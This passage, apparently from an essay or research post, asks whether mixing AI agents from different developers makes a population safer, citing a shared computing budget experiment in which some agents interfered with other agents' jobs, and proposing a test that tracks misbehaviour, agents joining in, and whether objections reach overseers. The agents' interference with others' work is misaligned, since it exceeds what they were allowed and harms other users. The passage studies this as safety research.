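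The shared computing budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues comes closer to showing the kind of difference the argument requires, since only some developers' agents interfered with other agents' jobs. But an agent that doesn't interfere won't necessarily stop others from doing so.

A direct test would put uniform and mixed populations of the same size through the same simulated incidents. It should include a uniform population of each model, because a mixture could look safer just by containing fewer copies of the worst model. It should also record how often any agent misbehaved, how many others joined in, and whether an objection reached someone with the power to stop them.
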